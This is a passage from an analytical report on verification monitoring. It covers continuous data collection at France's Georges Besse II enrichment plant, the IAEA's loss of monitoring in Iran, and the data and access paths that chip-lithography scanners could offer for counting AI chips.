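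At first, inspectors used the conventional approach of monthly visits and random checks. Orano had to keep every cylinder that arrived at the plant or left the process until the next inspection. At a plant this large, the approach tied up many cylinders and took a lot of inspectors' time.

From 2008 the operator, the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA worked on an alternative using Orano's own instruments. The IAEA has applied the resulting approach since November 2020, and Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues describe it in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*. The approach relies on load cells at the feed and withdrawal stations, accountancy scales, and mass spectrometers, which separate atoms or molecules by mass and so measure the proportion of U-235.

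At each station, a local weight controller converts the load cells' analogue signal into a digital weight and passes it to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that helps run the station. The system collects the weight from this computer, not directly from the load cell. A data concentrator gathers the readings, which then pass through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, to databases on Euratom servers. Data from the plant's two enrichment buildings are collected separately for security, and each building has its own pair of redundant servers. Data from the accountancy scales and mass spectrometers come from the operator's other systems.

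The diode protects Orano by stopping malicious code from travelling from the inspectors' computers into the plant. A cyber-attack on such an automated plant could endanger safety. France's national cybersecurity agency advised on the project. The Euratom computers also sit in dedicated rooms, isolated from outside networks, and their software updates first go through a malware-scanning terminal that the operator maintains. Under Tolk and Zendel's rules, the inspectorate controls updates to shared equipment, but here the operator also checks them.

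Orano can still send false data through the diode in the permitted direction. Inspectors are protected only once the data reach the servers, where Orano can no longer rewrite them.

### Why every ten minutes?

The parties considered splitting the analogue signal from each load cell so that one branch went directly to the inspectors. Vial and colleagues say only that this seemed unrealistic, but a decision on confidentiality had already ruled it out in practice. The parties had agreed early on that the operator would supply weights at a fixed interval, now ten minutes, because continuous data would show rapid changes in flow, which might reveal commercial information or details of the centrifuges' performance. Splitting the signal could also have disturbed the readings that the operator uses to avoid overfilling cylinders.

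Ten minutes between readings is a reasonable compromise. A product cylinder filling at 18 kilograms an hour gains 3 kilograms in that time, not much more than the 1.8 kilograms of uncertainty that Garner and Whitaker expect in a single weighing. Inspectors can follow the cylinder as it fills but will learn little about brief fluctuations in flow.

For accounting, the interval could be much longer. Garner and Whitaker suggest that feed stations might need a reading every two hours, but product and tails stations only one every six. They also mention that more frequent readings help inspectors judge whether the data are authentic. Someone inventing a five-day filling curve for Georges Besse II would have to supply 720 plausible points instead of 20.

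### How Inspector Studio checks the balance

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote Inspector Studio, the software that analyses the data, in cooperation with the IAEA. An inspector selects a period and a module, which is a group of cascades with its own stations. The software identifies every cylinder connected during that period and retrieves its weights from the accountancy scale or, if there is no scale reading, from the station's load cells. It compares the scale and load-cell weights, then checks whether the uranium and U-235 leaving the module match what went in.

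If they do, the software can work out the enrichment of a product cylinder from the enrichment reported for the tails, or the reverse. Take the earlier example, in which 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium give 108.5 kilograms of product and 891.5 of tails. With the tails at 0.25 per cent, the product must be:

(1,000 × 0.711 − 891.5 × 0.25) / 108.5 = 4.50 per cent

The result depends heavily on the tails reading, because there is about eight times as much tails as product. If the tails were really at 0.19 per cent, the product would be at 5.0 per cent, with all the weights unchanged. A spectrometer that wrongly read 0.25 per cent would hide the difference. Inspectors therefore need a measurement of enrichment that the operator does not control.

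If the weights are correct and the feed is natural uranium, they alone can still rule out anything close to weapons-grade uranium. The 1,000 kilograms of feed contain 7.11 kilograms of U-235. Even if all of it went into the 108.5 kilograms of product, the enrichment could be no more than 6.6 per cent. To make 20 per cent uranium from the same feed, with tails at 0.25 per cent, the plant would have to cut its product to about 23 kilograms, roughly a fifth of the normal amount, which would be hard to miss. *Development and Functionalities of a Software Tool* (Richir, Lebrun and colleagues, 2017) describes graphs of the ratios between flows that help inspectors confirm that the plant has run as declared.

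The filling curves also help inspectors check what a cylinder contains. An inspector who only weighs a cylinder has to assume that the contents are all UF6 and that the recorded weight of the empty cylinder is correct. A record of the cylinder filling at a withdrawal station at the normal rate makes it much less likely that someone has added other material to make up the weight.

Hidden feed should also be easier to detect. The load cells cover all the feed and withdrawal stations, so the data would show an undeclared cylinder losing weight as it supplied gas, and the recorded flows would not balance. Vial and colleagues say this makes detection dramatically more likely than with traditional inspection. They don't quantify the improvement, and their claim assumes that the operator is not altering the data. Inspector Studio also leaves out the plant's blending unit, whose data the system collects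 separately.

### What inspectors still do at the plant

Inspectors still verify the plant's inventory once a year. They visit once beforehand to evaluate the recorded flows and once afterwards to complete the checks. They also confirm that the plant's layout matches its declared design. They take samples and measure a small, fixed number of cylinders with their own instruments to check the quality of the operator's data. Before the new system, the operator had to disconnect cylinders from the process for the annual inventory so that inspectors could verify the material in them. Inspectors can now use the load-cell record instead.

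Unannounced visits provide the main check on whether the data are genuine. *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme*, by Gonçalves, Abousahl and Frigola, traces them to a compromise in the early 1980s, when an international working group sought a way to inspect centrifuge plants without exposing their technology. During these visits to Georges Besse II, inspectors count the cylinders connected to the feed stations and compare the count with the record. They also take gas samples from the header pipes for laboratory analysis, which would reveal if a spectrometer was reporting tails at 0.25 per cent when they were really at 0.19.

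These checks are more effective because the servers receive data continuously. An operator who was falsifying the record would already have sent a false reading within the previous ten minutes and could not withdraw it when inspectors arrived. Whether a visit coincides with the falsification depends largely on how long the deception has to last. If inspectors made six visits a year at random, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one in any given month. A year-long falsification would almost certainly coincide with a visit, but one lasting a few days probably would not.

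The weights do not identify the cylinders, and Vial and colleagues note that UF6 cylinders still lack unique identification. Gonçalves and colleagues describe a laser system that recognises each cylinder by the microscopic shape of its surface. An inspector scans the feed cylinders in advance, and a fixed unit checks them as they pass along a corridor. The system had given good results after a year of field testing, and would make it harder to substitute one cylinder for another.

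### What the new approach saved

The data now cover the weight and enrichment of every product and tails cylinder, whereas inspectors previously selected cylinders at random. The IAEA has suspended its scheduled monthly inspections, and Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for them. Inspections at the plant now take the agency 60 per cent fewer person-days. During the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors could still calculate balances over long periods even though they could not travel freely.

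Euratom's effort has stayed the same. Its inspectors visit more often than the IAEA's, maintain the computers, and carry out physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates. Part of the IAEA's saving therefore depends on Euratom doing maintenance and additional checks that an inspectorate working alone would have to do itself. If the two had previously spent equal time at the plant, their combined effort would have fallen by 30 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the IAEA alone.

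Most of this evidence comes from the parties that built the system. Staff of the French government, Euratom and the IAEA wrote the account, and they thank Orano's staff for their help. Two of them, Lebrun and Richir, also worked on the 2017 description of the software. They are therefore well placed to know how the system works, and the number of inspection days is a simple count. Their judgement that the system has made safeguards more effective calls for more caution, because they wrote after only a few months of full use and describe no exercise in which someone tried to fool the system with false data.

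### Would data from the control room be enough?

Collecting data close to the sensors took a lot of work and money, mostly because of cybersecurity. Vial and colleagues conclude that other plants could instead share weights from their central control systems, provided the data pass into the inspectorates' custody continuously and in real time. They add that inspectors may need additional measures, including being present themselves, to make sure the data are authentic.

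There are good reasons to move the collection point to one central system. Inspectors at Georges Besse II already depend on load cells, weight controllers and logic controllers that belong to Orano, so they would not lose an independent measurement. Inspector Studio could analyse the data in the same way wherever they came from. The connection would also be easier to secure and cheaper to install, which could persuade operators who would refuse anything closer to their process equipment.

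But the central system combines the readings from all the stations, so an operator could use a program there to conceal a feed cylinder and the product and tails made from it. The program could remove all three flows from the data before sending them, and the remaining figures would still balance. To conceal them where the data are collected now, the operator would have to coordinate false readings from several controllers. An adversary with a State's resources could do this, but it would take more work and leave more room for mistakes.

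Real-time custody would not solve this problem, since it only prevents changes to the data after they arrive. Inspectors would have to find the hidden cylinders by visiting the stations, or use their own measurements to detect a discrepancy. They need those visits more when they have fewer independent instruments. Central data therefore look adequate for a plant like Georges Besse II, where Euratom inspectors visit often and both inspectorates can take samples without warning.

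The plant is also an easy case because France already has nuclear weapons, so it has little reason to divert uranium secretly from a commercial plant under inspection. In a State that might want its first weapon, the inspectorate would have much more reason to insist on data from close to the sensors and on some instruments of its own.

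## What happens when unattended monitoring is interrupted?

Unattended monitoring can stop because equipment fails, or because the host State withholds the data or demands the equipment's removal. Inspectors can usually work out what happened during a technical failure. Iran cut off the IAEA's access to its recordings in 2021 and demanded the removal of the agency's equipment in 2022, and the agency has concluded that it will never recover some of the information it missed.

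### Failures of the network, power or sensors

Instruments regularly send state-of-health messages, so a missing or abnormal one is usually the first sign of trouble. What inspectors lose depends on which part has failed.

If the network fails, the instrument keeps measuring and stores its signed records. The collecting computer fetches the backlog when the connection returns, so the inspectorate loses data only if the instrument's memory fills up first. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* describes OLEM's protections against such failures: backup power at several points, a network that can repair its own connections, and support nodes that supply groups of monitors with power and network connections. At Natanz in Iran, a computer in a sealed central cabinet performed the calculations and stored the results. The IAEA said in 2016 that the system had spare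 components and could run on batteries.

A power failure does more damage, because recording stops when the batteries run out. Battery life varies by instrument, and one IAEA neutron detector for casks of spent reactor fuel can record for up to eight weeks. The last record before the gap and the first one after it show when the gap began and ended, provided the clock kept running, which the clock in Sandia's first EDAS box did not.

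Sensor failures are harder to spot, since the instrument may keep sending correctly signed readings. A dead gamma-ray detector is obvious, because even an empty pipe has uranium on its walls and should produce some counts. A pressure gauge stuck at one value is also detectable once the count rate changes and the pressure reading does not. Slow drift can go unnoticed until someone recalibrates the instrument.

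After a short gap, the best evidence is usually the uranium. Suppose the monitor on a product pipe records nothing for 12 hours and the operator uses that time to make uranium enriched to 20 per cent. A cylinder that normally gains 216 kilograms in 12 hours would gain only about 46, because the same feed yields roughly a fifth as much product. After five days of filling, the cylinder would be 170 kilograms lighter than expected, and its contents would average 4.86 per cent enrichment instead of 4.50. Inspectors could find both discrepancies with a scale and a laboratory sample. If the operator had sent the gas to a different cylinder, inspectors would need the load-cell record, camera images or a count of the cylinders.

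An operator could also stage a failure by cutting the power until the batteries died. Inspectors would therefore want to know whether outages keep happening at one plant, whether they coincide with unusual production, and whether other instruments on the same supply failed too.

### How soon inspectors notice

Under the IAEA's standard practice, equipment that does not regularly transmit data to Vienna must be serviced at least every three months, according to the agency's report to its Board of Governors, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Inspectors have to replace the memory cards and batteries within that time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2021), an American research group. If an instrument failed at a random moment and nobody checked it between services, the failure would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average.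 With remote transmission and daily technical reviews, staff in Vienna should notice within a few working days.

Remote transmission also protects data collected before an interruption. A State can cut the connection at any time, but it cannot take back readings that have already reached Vienna. Inspectors can get recordings stored in the plant only if the State keeps them and eventually hands them over.

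### Monitoring at Natanz from 2016

Shortly before the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect on 16 January 2016, the IAEA installed OLEM at the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz to verify that Iran kept enrichment at or below 3.67 per cent. Iran resumed enrichment at the plant on 23 January, and the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed a month later that the monitors were in use. The monitors sent their status to inspectors within the nuclear site. Inspectors could also enter the plant daily on request, so they could discover a fault without waiting for a quarterly service.

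Iran kept allowing online enrichment monitoring after it exceeded the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit in July 2019 and began producing uranium enriched to 20 per cent at Fordow, another enrichment plant, in January 2021. The IAEA still reported on 23 February 2021 that Iran "continued to permit" the monitoring, but Iran stopped permitting it after that day.

### Recordings the IAEA could not see

Eight days earlier, Iran had told the agency that it would end the agreement's voluntary measures, including the "use of modern technologies". On 21 February the two sides reached a temporary understanding that the IAEA's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran. In a statement carried by Press TV (2021), Iran's state broadcaster, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran said that Iran would share the data if other countries fully lifted their sanctions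 within three months. Otherwise, it would "erase them forever".

Iran did not carry out the threat. In May it agreed to keep the recordings for another month, until 24 June, and then it stopped answering the agency's letters about them. In its report of 25 June 2021, the IAEA called for an immediate response. For the next few weeks, the agency had only informal indications from Iranian officials that the agency's equipment was still running. From 25 May its inspectors could not check the equipment or change the storage media, and the three-month limit for servicing passed around 24 August.

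On 12 September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment. The used storage media would stay in Iran under two seals, one from each side, according to the IAEA's report of that day. Inspectors serviced the equipment between 20 and 22 September, almost four weeks late, at every location except a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, according to the IAEA's report of 26 September. If a battery had died or a memory card had filled up in those four weeks, there would be a gap that nobody could detect without examining the recordings.

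Iran then allowed servicing every three months until June 2022. By then, more than 15 months of recordings had accumulated that the agency had not seen. The agency's seals and OLEM's signatures protected the integrity of the data, but the agency could not access it because the recordings were held in Iran under Iranian seals. According to the Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Iran's envoy said that the agency would not receive the cameras' memory cards until Iran resumed implementing the 2015 agreement.

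### The removal of the equipment in 2022

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that the cameras, OLEM and a flow meter went beyond its commitments under its basic safeguards agreement and would have to be removed. The IAEA's report of 9 June 2022 likewise described them as equipment for monitoring the 2015 agreement. Between 9 and 11 June the agency removed 27 cameras, the OLEM at Natanz and the flow monitor at the Khondab heavy-water plant. It stored the equipment at the sites under its own seals.

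The agency owned OLEM, but Iran could end the monitoring by withdrawing its consent, and the inspectors dismantled the system themselves. Better encryption or stronger seals would not have prevented this.

At first the IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the earlier recordings if it could reinstall the equipment within three or four weeks and the recordings stayed under seal. A longer interruption would require much stricter inspection. By the agency's report of 7 September 2022, the interruption had lasted more than 12 weeks.

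### What the IAEA could not reconstruct

According to the September report, recovery would require Iran to hand over all its records for the missing period. The agency would have to check the records for consistency, apply additional inspection measures, and check whether the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, the agency expected considerable difficulty confirming Iran's declared stocks of centrifuges and heavy water.

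Inspectors have continuity of knowledge about an item or stock when they have an unbroken record of it since they last verified it. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost this continuity for Iran's centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

Enriched uranium was not on that list. Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants after February 2021, though no longer daily on request. They could measure the product once Iran had removed it from the process, but could only estimate what was still inside. The agency estimated that the total enriched stockpile in August 2022 was 3,940.9 kilograms of uranium. Inspectors can weigh and sample product weeks after it goes into declared cylinders, but a centrifuge rotor made while the cameras are off may never be brought to a place they visit.

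Losing OLEM also mattered less than it might have because the system covered only one plant. Iran made its 60 per cent uranium at a separate pilot plant at Natanz, starting in April 2021. Environmental samples that inspectors took there on 22 April, two months after losing access to OLEM's data, showed enrichment of up to 63 per cent. Older methods could still reveal high enrichment, although more slowly. Losing the cameras in the centrifuge workshops probably did more lasting harm.

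### After the attacks of June 2025

Even these older methods need inspectors in the country. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. As a safety precaution, the agency halted its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which again denied inspectors access.

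The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of U-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that inspectors are supposed to detect within a month. By September 2025 the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the enriched uranium too, according to a passage that the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes. In June 2026 the agency said it could provide no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, or on whether Iran was still enriching uranium.

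Satellite images are a poor substitute for unattended monitoring. In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels because the images could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium. Iran refused, and new US and Israeli attacks began on 28 February.

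Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant, but by late November 2026 Iran had not let them back into any of the facilities bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring under the threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

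In 2022 Iran could describe OLEM as a voluntary measure, but the access it now refuses is an obligation under its safeguards agreement, which the IAEA says no State may suspend under any circumstances. The agency therefore has much better grounds for complaint than it had in 2022, but its inspectors still cannot enter the plants.

### What an interruption proves

When a host cuts off monitoring, that is some evidence that it is hiding something, because a cheating government has more reason to do it. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely an honest government would be to do the same. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance of secret production, and that a cheating government would be twice as likely as an honest one to demand the equipment's removal. The removal should raise their estimate to about 18 per cent, which would justify closer inspection but not an accusation.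 In 2021 Iran openly tied the recordings to sanctions relief, so it had a reason to withhold them whether or not it was hiding anything.

Sometimes the cause of the interruption is in dispute. In June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the workshop at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September. One was in pieces, another was badly damaged and two seemed intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

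Iran said that the sabotage had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that the memory card had simply vanished and called its disappearance "very strange", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. The card's absence alone does not show whether Iran's account was true. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, under an agreement that let its security officials examine a sample camera first. By then the workshop had been without cameras for about six months, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in that time.

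## What data does a lithography scanner produce, and who controls it?

Iran cut off the IAEA's access to recordings that the agency's own instruments had made. A lithography scanner records far more data than an enrichment monitor, but no inspectorate owns any of it. The fab that runs the scanner keeps most of the data, and some goes to the manufacturer. ASML, the largest manufacturer, puts the output of its machines and their measuring systems at several terabytes a day, but only a tiny part of that would help anyone count chips.

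### One wafer, step by step

Fabs move wafers in lots, usually up to 25 in a sealed carrier. When a lot reaches the scanner, the fab's control computer sends the machine a job that names the lot, the recipe and the reticle, or mask. The recipe holds the settings for the layer being printed, such as the dose of light and the positions of the fields. The scanner logs the carrier's arrival and the slot each wafer came from.

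The machine then loads a wafer and aligns it to the reticle, as *Photolithography Control System* (2024) describes. Sensors find marks on the wafer and record how far each one is from its expected position. An older ASML machine needs at least two marks and can use up to 25, according to RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Operations Manual* (2022). A production scanner has little time to measure more, because it must finish measuring one wafer while it exposes the previous one. Fabs can't check the finished alignment of every wafer, so ASML developed software that predicts it from the scanner's mark readings, as Digital Engineering 24/7 explains.

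Next the scanner measures the height and tilt of the wafer's surface, because the projected image is sharp only within a very shallow depth. It then exposes the fields one by one while a control system regulates the dose. The logs can include start and finish times, dose, focus, stage movement errors, and alarms. If the fab has to strip and reprint a layer, the log shows an extra pass for the same wafer.

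*EUV Industrialization*, an ASML presentation (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), gives a speed of 160 wafers an hour for one EUV model, the NXE:3600D. At that speed, the machine spends 22.5 seconds on each wafer. ASML's standard test wafer has 96 fields, so each field takes less than a quarter of a second.

In a DUV scanner, the light comes from a pulsed laser, often built by a different company, and the laser keeps its own records. *Technology for monitoring shot-level light source performance data* (Matsunaga, Kakizaki et al., 2014) describes a system from the Japanese manufacturer Gigaphoton that records the energy, wavelength and bandwidth of the light for each field. The scanner signals the laser when to fire, and the system uses the pattern of these signals to identify when each field and each wafer starts and ends. It can therefore count wafers without any information from the fab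 about what it is printing. The American manufacturer Cymer announced a similar wafer-level tool (Cymer, 2011) and reported installations at several chipmakers' sites (Cymer, 2012). ASML bought Cymer in 2013, so in an ASML scanner with a Cymer laser, the scanner's and the laser's records come from one vendor's equipment.

### Counting chips and protecting secrets

| Record | Use in counting chips | What it could reveal |
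|---|---|---|
| Wafer and lot identity | Separates new wafers from repeat passes | Size and timing of customers' orders |
| Reticle and recipe names | Link a pass to a layer and a product | Customers and product mix |
| Number and size of fields | Limit the chips per wafer | Some details of the chip's layout |
| Start and finish times | Give the number and rate of passes | The fab's productivity |
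| Dose and focus | Little direct use | How the fab prints a difficult layer |
| Alignment and surface height | Little direct use | Quality of the fab's process |
| Errors and interrupted passes | Help to exclude failed exposures | Reliability and rework |
| Laser firing pattern | Gives a second count of wafers and fields | Productivity |

In the earlier example of 20 exposures per wafer, 100,000 exposures could mean 5,000 finished wafers or 10,000 half-finished ones. Inspectors could tell which if the data identified each wafer. They could then multiply the number of finished wafers by the number of chips that fit on each. At 60 large AI processors per wafer, 5,000 finished wafers would hold 300,000 processors, including defective ones.

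A scanner's data identify a product only by the names of its recipe and reticle. The fab assigns those names, so a fab that wanted to pass off AI processors as phone chips could rename both. Field size might not reveal the change, because fabs usually pack several small chips into one large field. To check, an inspector would have to examine the reticle or the printed wafer, and both contain the customer's design.

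Inspectors do not need the most sensitive settings for a basic count, though these would help them check one. The light that reaches the wafers is roughly the dose multiplied by the exposed area, so 3,000 wafers at 30 millijoules per square centimetre take as much light as 1,500 at 60. An inspector who knew only the total light could not distinguish the two cases, just as OLEM cannot calculate enrichment from a count rate without the gas density.

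### The path to the fab's computers

Most chipmaking machines communicate with the fab's central computer, called the host, through SECS/GEM, a family of standards published by the industry association SEMI. According to SEMI, the E5 standard defines the messages and E30 defines how a machine should use them. A third standard, E37, defines HSMS, the protocol that carries the messages over the fab's network.

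*Secured SECS/GEM* (Jaisan, Manickam and colleagues, 2021) explains that each message has a stream number for its subject and a function number for the particular message. Stream 7, for example, deals with recipes. Odd function numbers mark requests and even ones mark replies. The host can use this interface to follow everything the machine does, send it recipes and control it.

The host also controls much of what the machine reports. It can link any reading to any event, such as the end of a wafer, according to PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026). (PDF Solutions sells data software to chipmakers and helps lead the committees that write these standards.) Readings the host never requests do not enter the fab's database by this route. The fab can also delay, edit or delete whatever does arrive. This is normal for a company handling its own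 production data, but it means that SECS/GEM records are entirely operator data.

The protocol does not protect messages from outsiders either. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), a proposal for a secure version, describes HSMS as open to spying, tampering and impersonation. Neither the machine nor the host can check the other's identity. If no host is connected, any software with the machine's network address, port and device number can connect as the host. The designers assumed that the fab's network would be isolated.

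Jaisan and colleagues compare the danger to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran. Stuxnet recorded normal readings and replayed them to the operators during the attack. A fab could deceive an inspector in the same way by replaying messages from a quiet week while its scanners printed undeclared wafers. Safeguards instruments prevent this with signed timestamps and serial numbers, which HSMS lacks.

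Jaisan and colleagues propose encrypting each message and adding a code that reveals any change. In their tests, this added 0.8 milliseconds to sending a message and 0.37 to receiving one, so speed is not a serious obstacle. SEMI's task force prefers TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The task force's first ballot failed in February 2026, according to SEMI's *Information & Control North America TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2026). A revised version failed that spring on a minor procedural point, though PDF Solutions reported strong agreement on the technical direction. The committee scheduled its next decisions for October.

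Neither solution would let inspectors verify that a record is authentic and unaltered, as a signed OLEM reading does. The encryption that Jaisan and colleagues tested uses a key that the machine and the host share, so the host could forge a record. TLS protects a message only until it reaches the host, where the fab can change it. Both would keep out a thief or saboteur, but an inspector's main worry is that the fab, which owns the network, could falsify the records.

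Fabs can collect more detailed readings through another set of standards, Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA), also called Interface A. In an article for SEMI, Fahad Golra of the software company Agileo Automation explains that EDA already requires any program requesting data to prove its identity, and that it can limit which data each program receives. EDA would therefore be a better starting point for giving an outsider a restricted view, but these checks don't verify that the data is accurate. A new version of EDA was still unfinished in spring 2026 because one of the standards it depends on had failed its ballot.

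Even the laser's separate count can end up in the same system as the scanner's log. Cymer advertised that a fab could upload its light-source data to the fab-wide fault-detection system. If inspectors received both logs from that system, one person might be able to alter the two together.

Chipmakers want better evidence about the state of their machines. Golra argues that they need continuing proof that a machine is running approved software, not just a certificate from the day it arrived. According to SEMI, a standard published in October 2024 has suppliers report the operating system and version of each computer they connect to the factory network. PDF Solutions describes a proposal to add running programs, open network ports and user accounts, though support for the proposal was uncertain. These reports might help an inspector notice altered software, but they don't authenticate the equipment,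 because an adversary who controlled the computer could also falsify its report.

### The path to the manufacturer

A stopped scanner can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML, so fabs have a strong reason to give the manufacturer diagnostic data. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff and uses predictive diagnostics to plan maintenance. Its monitoring software compares machines with a database of benchmarks to find lost productivity. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a support engineer who starts the day with a report on customers' problems in the past 12 hours.

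ASML knows a lot about the machines, but it does not necessarily have a continuous record of production. Engineers at the site could report faults and repairs without the machines automatically sending data to the Netherlands. ASML also says that its datasets are "almost always incomplete" and that its data scientists have to fill in the picture. Filling gaps is sensible when the aim is to improve a machine, but an inspector might need the data from the hours that are missing.

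ASML writes the software that runs the scanner, so it has considerable influence over what data the scanner records. The fab has the machine in its building and on its network, so it can disconnect the machine, delay an upload or refuse to release certain files. Once a file reaches ASML, the fab can no longer change that copy, but ASML can. Comparing the two companies' copies would expose a change made by either company alone, but not a change made inside the scanner before anyone copied the log. ASML's public descriptions of its software and support do not mention the scanner signing records as it creates them.

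The service contracts that settle most of this are private. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times in May 2024, some customers, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, have joint service contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance themselves and can access their machines' systems. ASML says it cannot access customers' proprietary data. An inspector would care a great deal whether that data includes the identity of each wafer or only recipes and designs. ASML must receive wafer counts in some form, because it publishes them.

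### Reports of a remote shut-off

The same report said that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, two of whom said ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable" because it depends on constant contact with suppliers abroad for materials, spare parts and software diagnosis.

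If the report is right, ASML's link to an EUV machine can carry commands into the fab as well as data out of it. The data diode at Georges Besse II protects the plant by preventing such a two-way link. The operator of a fab under inspection would also worry about incoming commands, especially if the host government feared that the Netherlands or the United States might order a shutdown. The operator might disconnect the machine from ASML for that reason alone, and inspectors would then lose data without learning whether the fab was hiding anything.

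ASML could shut off a machine remotely without being able to watch production, because sending a stop command doesn't require receiving a list of wafers. ASML might also be unable to stop a machine after the fab cuts the connection, unless the machine needs regular permission to keep running, and the report does not include that detail. The sources said ASML also has control through maintenance, because EUV machines soon stop working without its spare parts. Withholding parts would take longer to stop a machine than a command would, but it would work even if the fab had disconnected the machine.

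Control over an instrument's software also affects whether its evidence can be trusted, which is why the IAEA restricts who can send commands to its instruments. If ASML can update a scanner remotely, a government that distrusts ASML could dispute any incriminating count from that scanner.

### What ASML's wafer totals measure

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, says that by the end of 2025 customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA EUV systems, its newest scanners, whose optics can print finer detail. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* reports that a 2026 ASML presentation put the total at 500,000 in December 2025. Both figures can be true, since the first is only a minimum, and they probably differ because of cut-off dates or rounding. But an inspector could not accept a difference of 100,000 wafers without an explanation.

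The total then grew quickly. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that High NA machines had made more than 1.35 million wafer exposures by mid-July 2026. Ten machines were running at four customers. In September, ASML and Intel announced that Intel alone had processed more than a million wafers (ASML, 2026). That total included wafers used to certify and test the machines early on, for research, and to produce some layers of one processor family, and many of them never became chips for sale.

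ASML had published more detailed figures for its standard EUV machines in 2023. Maas and colleagues showed that the cumulative number of wafers exposed rose from 4 million by the end of 2018 to 111 million by the end of 2022 and 124 million three months later. They also plotted the highest daily output of any machine for each week since 2018. The first time a machine exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day was in February 2022. That year, 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers, up from 15 in 2021.

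These totals must count passes through a machine, not separate wafers. A wafer makes a new pass each time it returns to a scanner for another layer, and the daily figures match the rate at which the machines make passes. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, the 52 million passes in 2022 would correspond to 2.6 million finished wafers.

Neither the presentation nor the annual report explains how ASML compiled its totals. The 2023 charts plot the best daily output for each week, which required daily figures from at least ASML's busiest machines. They also show how many machines passed half a million, which required yearly totals for individual machines. The numbers could have come from automatic uploads, from engineers reading counters during service visits, or from the fabs. The source matters because a total that ASML copied from a customer's report would still be operator data, even though ASML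 published it.

Outsiders have much less data. Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, tried to estimate quarterly output from ASML's cumulative figures. Chen had only five data points and filled in the missing quarters with a fourth-degree polynomial. Such a curve can pass exactly through any five points from different dates, so the fit cannot reveal an error in the totals.

Inspectors would need actual pass counts from each machine, not just the number of machines. ASML's cumulative shipments of these models grew from 127 to 181 during 2022, an average of 154. Across 154 machines, 52 million passes come to about 925 per machine per day, less than a third of the record. Some of the machines were still being installed, so the true average was probably higher. Even so, a fab with an average machine could perhaps double its output without exceeding what ASML had already seen elsewhere.

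### Which machines the manufacturer can see

Vendor coverage is best for EUV scanners, because ASML is the only manufacturer and the machines need its parts and frequent service. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company knows the location and operating state of every EUV machine, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯* (2026), a Chinese news report. Documents that ASML circulated during a dispute over whether an EUV machine had reached China listed 314 in operation and 26 decommissioned, according to All About Industries' *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China*. A machine's operating state does not show how many wafers it has exposed.

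DUV machines are more common and can run with less help from ASML. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, counts several hundred immersion DUV machines in China. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. They need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides at the fab.

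If ASML learned a machine's total only at those visits, the machine could do a lot of work before ASML found out. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical maximum for one machine at 2.4 million passes a year, or 1.2 million between visits. Making advanced chips without EUV takes roughly a hundred passes per wafer, counting repeated exposures, so one machine at full speed could complete the exposures for about 12,000 wafers before ASML's next visit. A counter inside the machine could still show the total at that visit, provided nobody had reset it.

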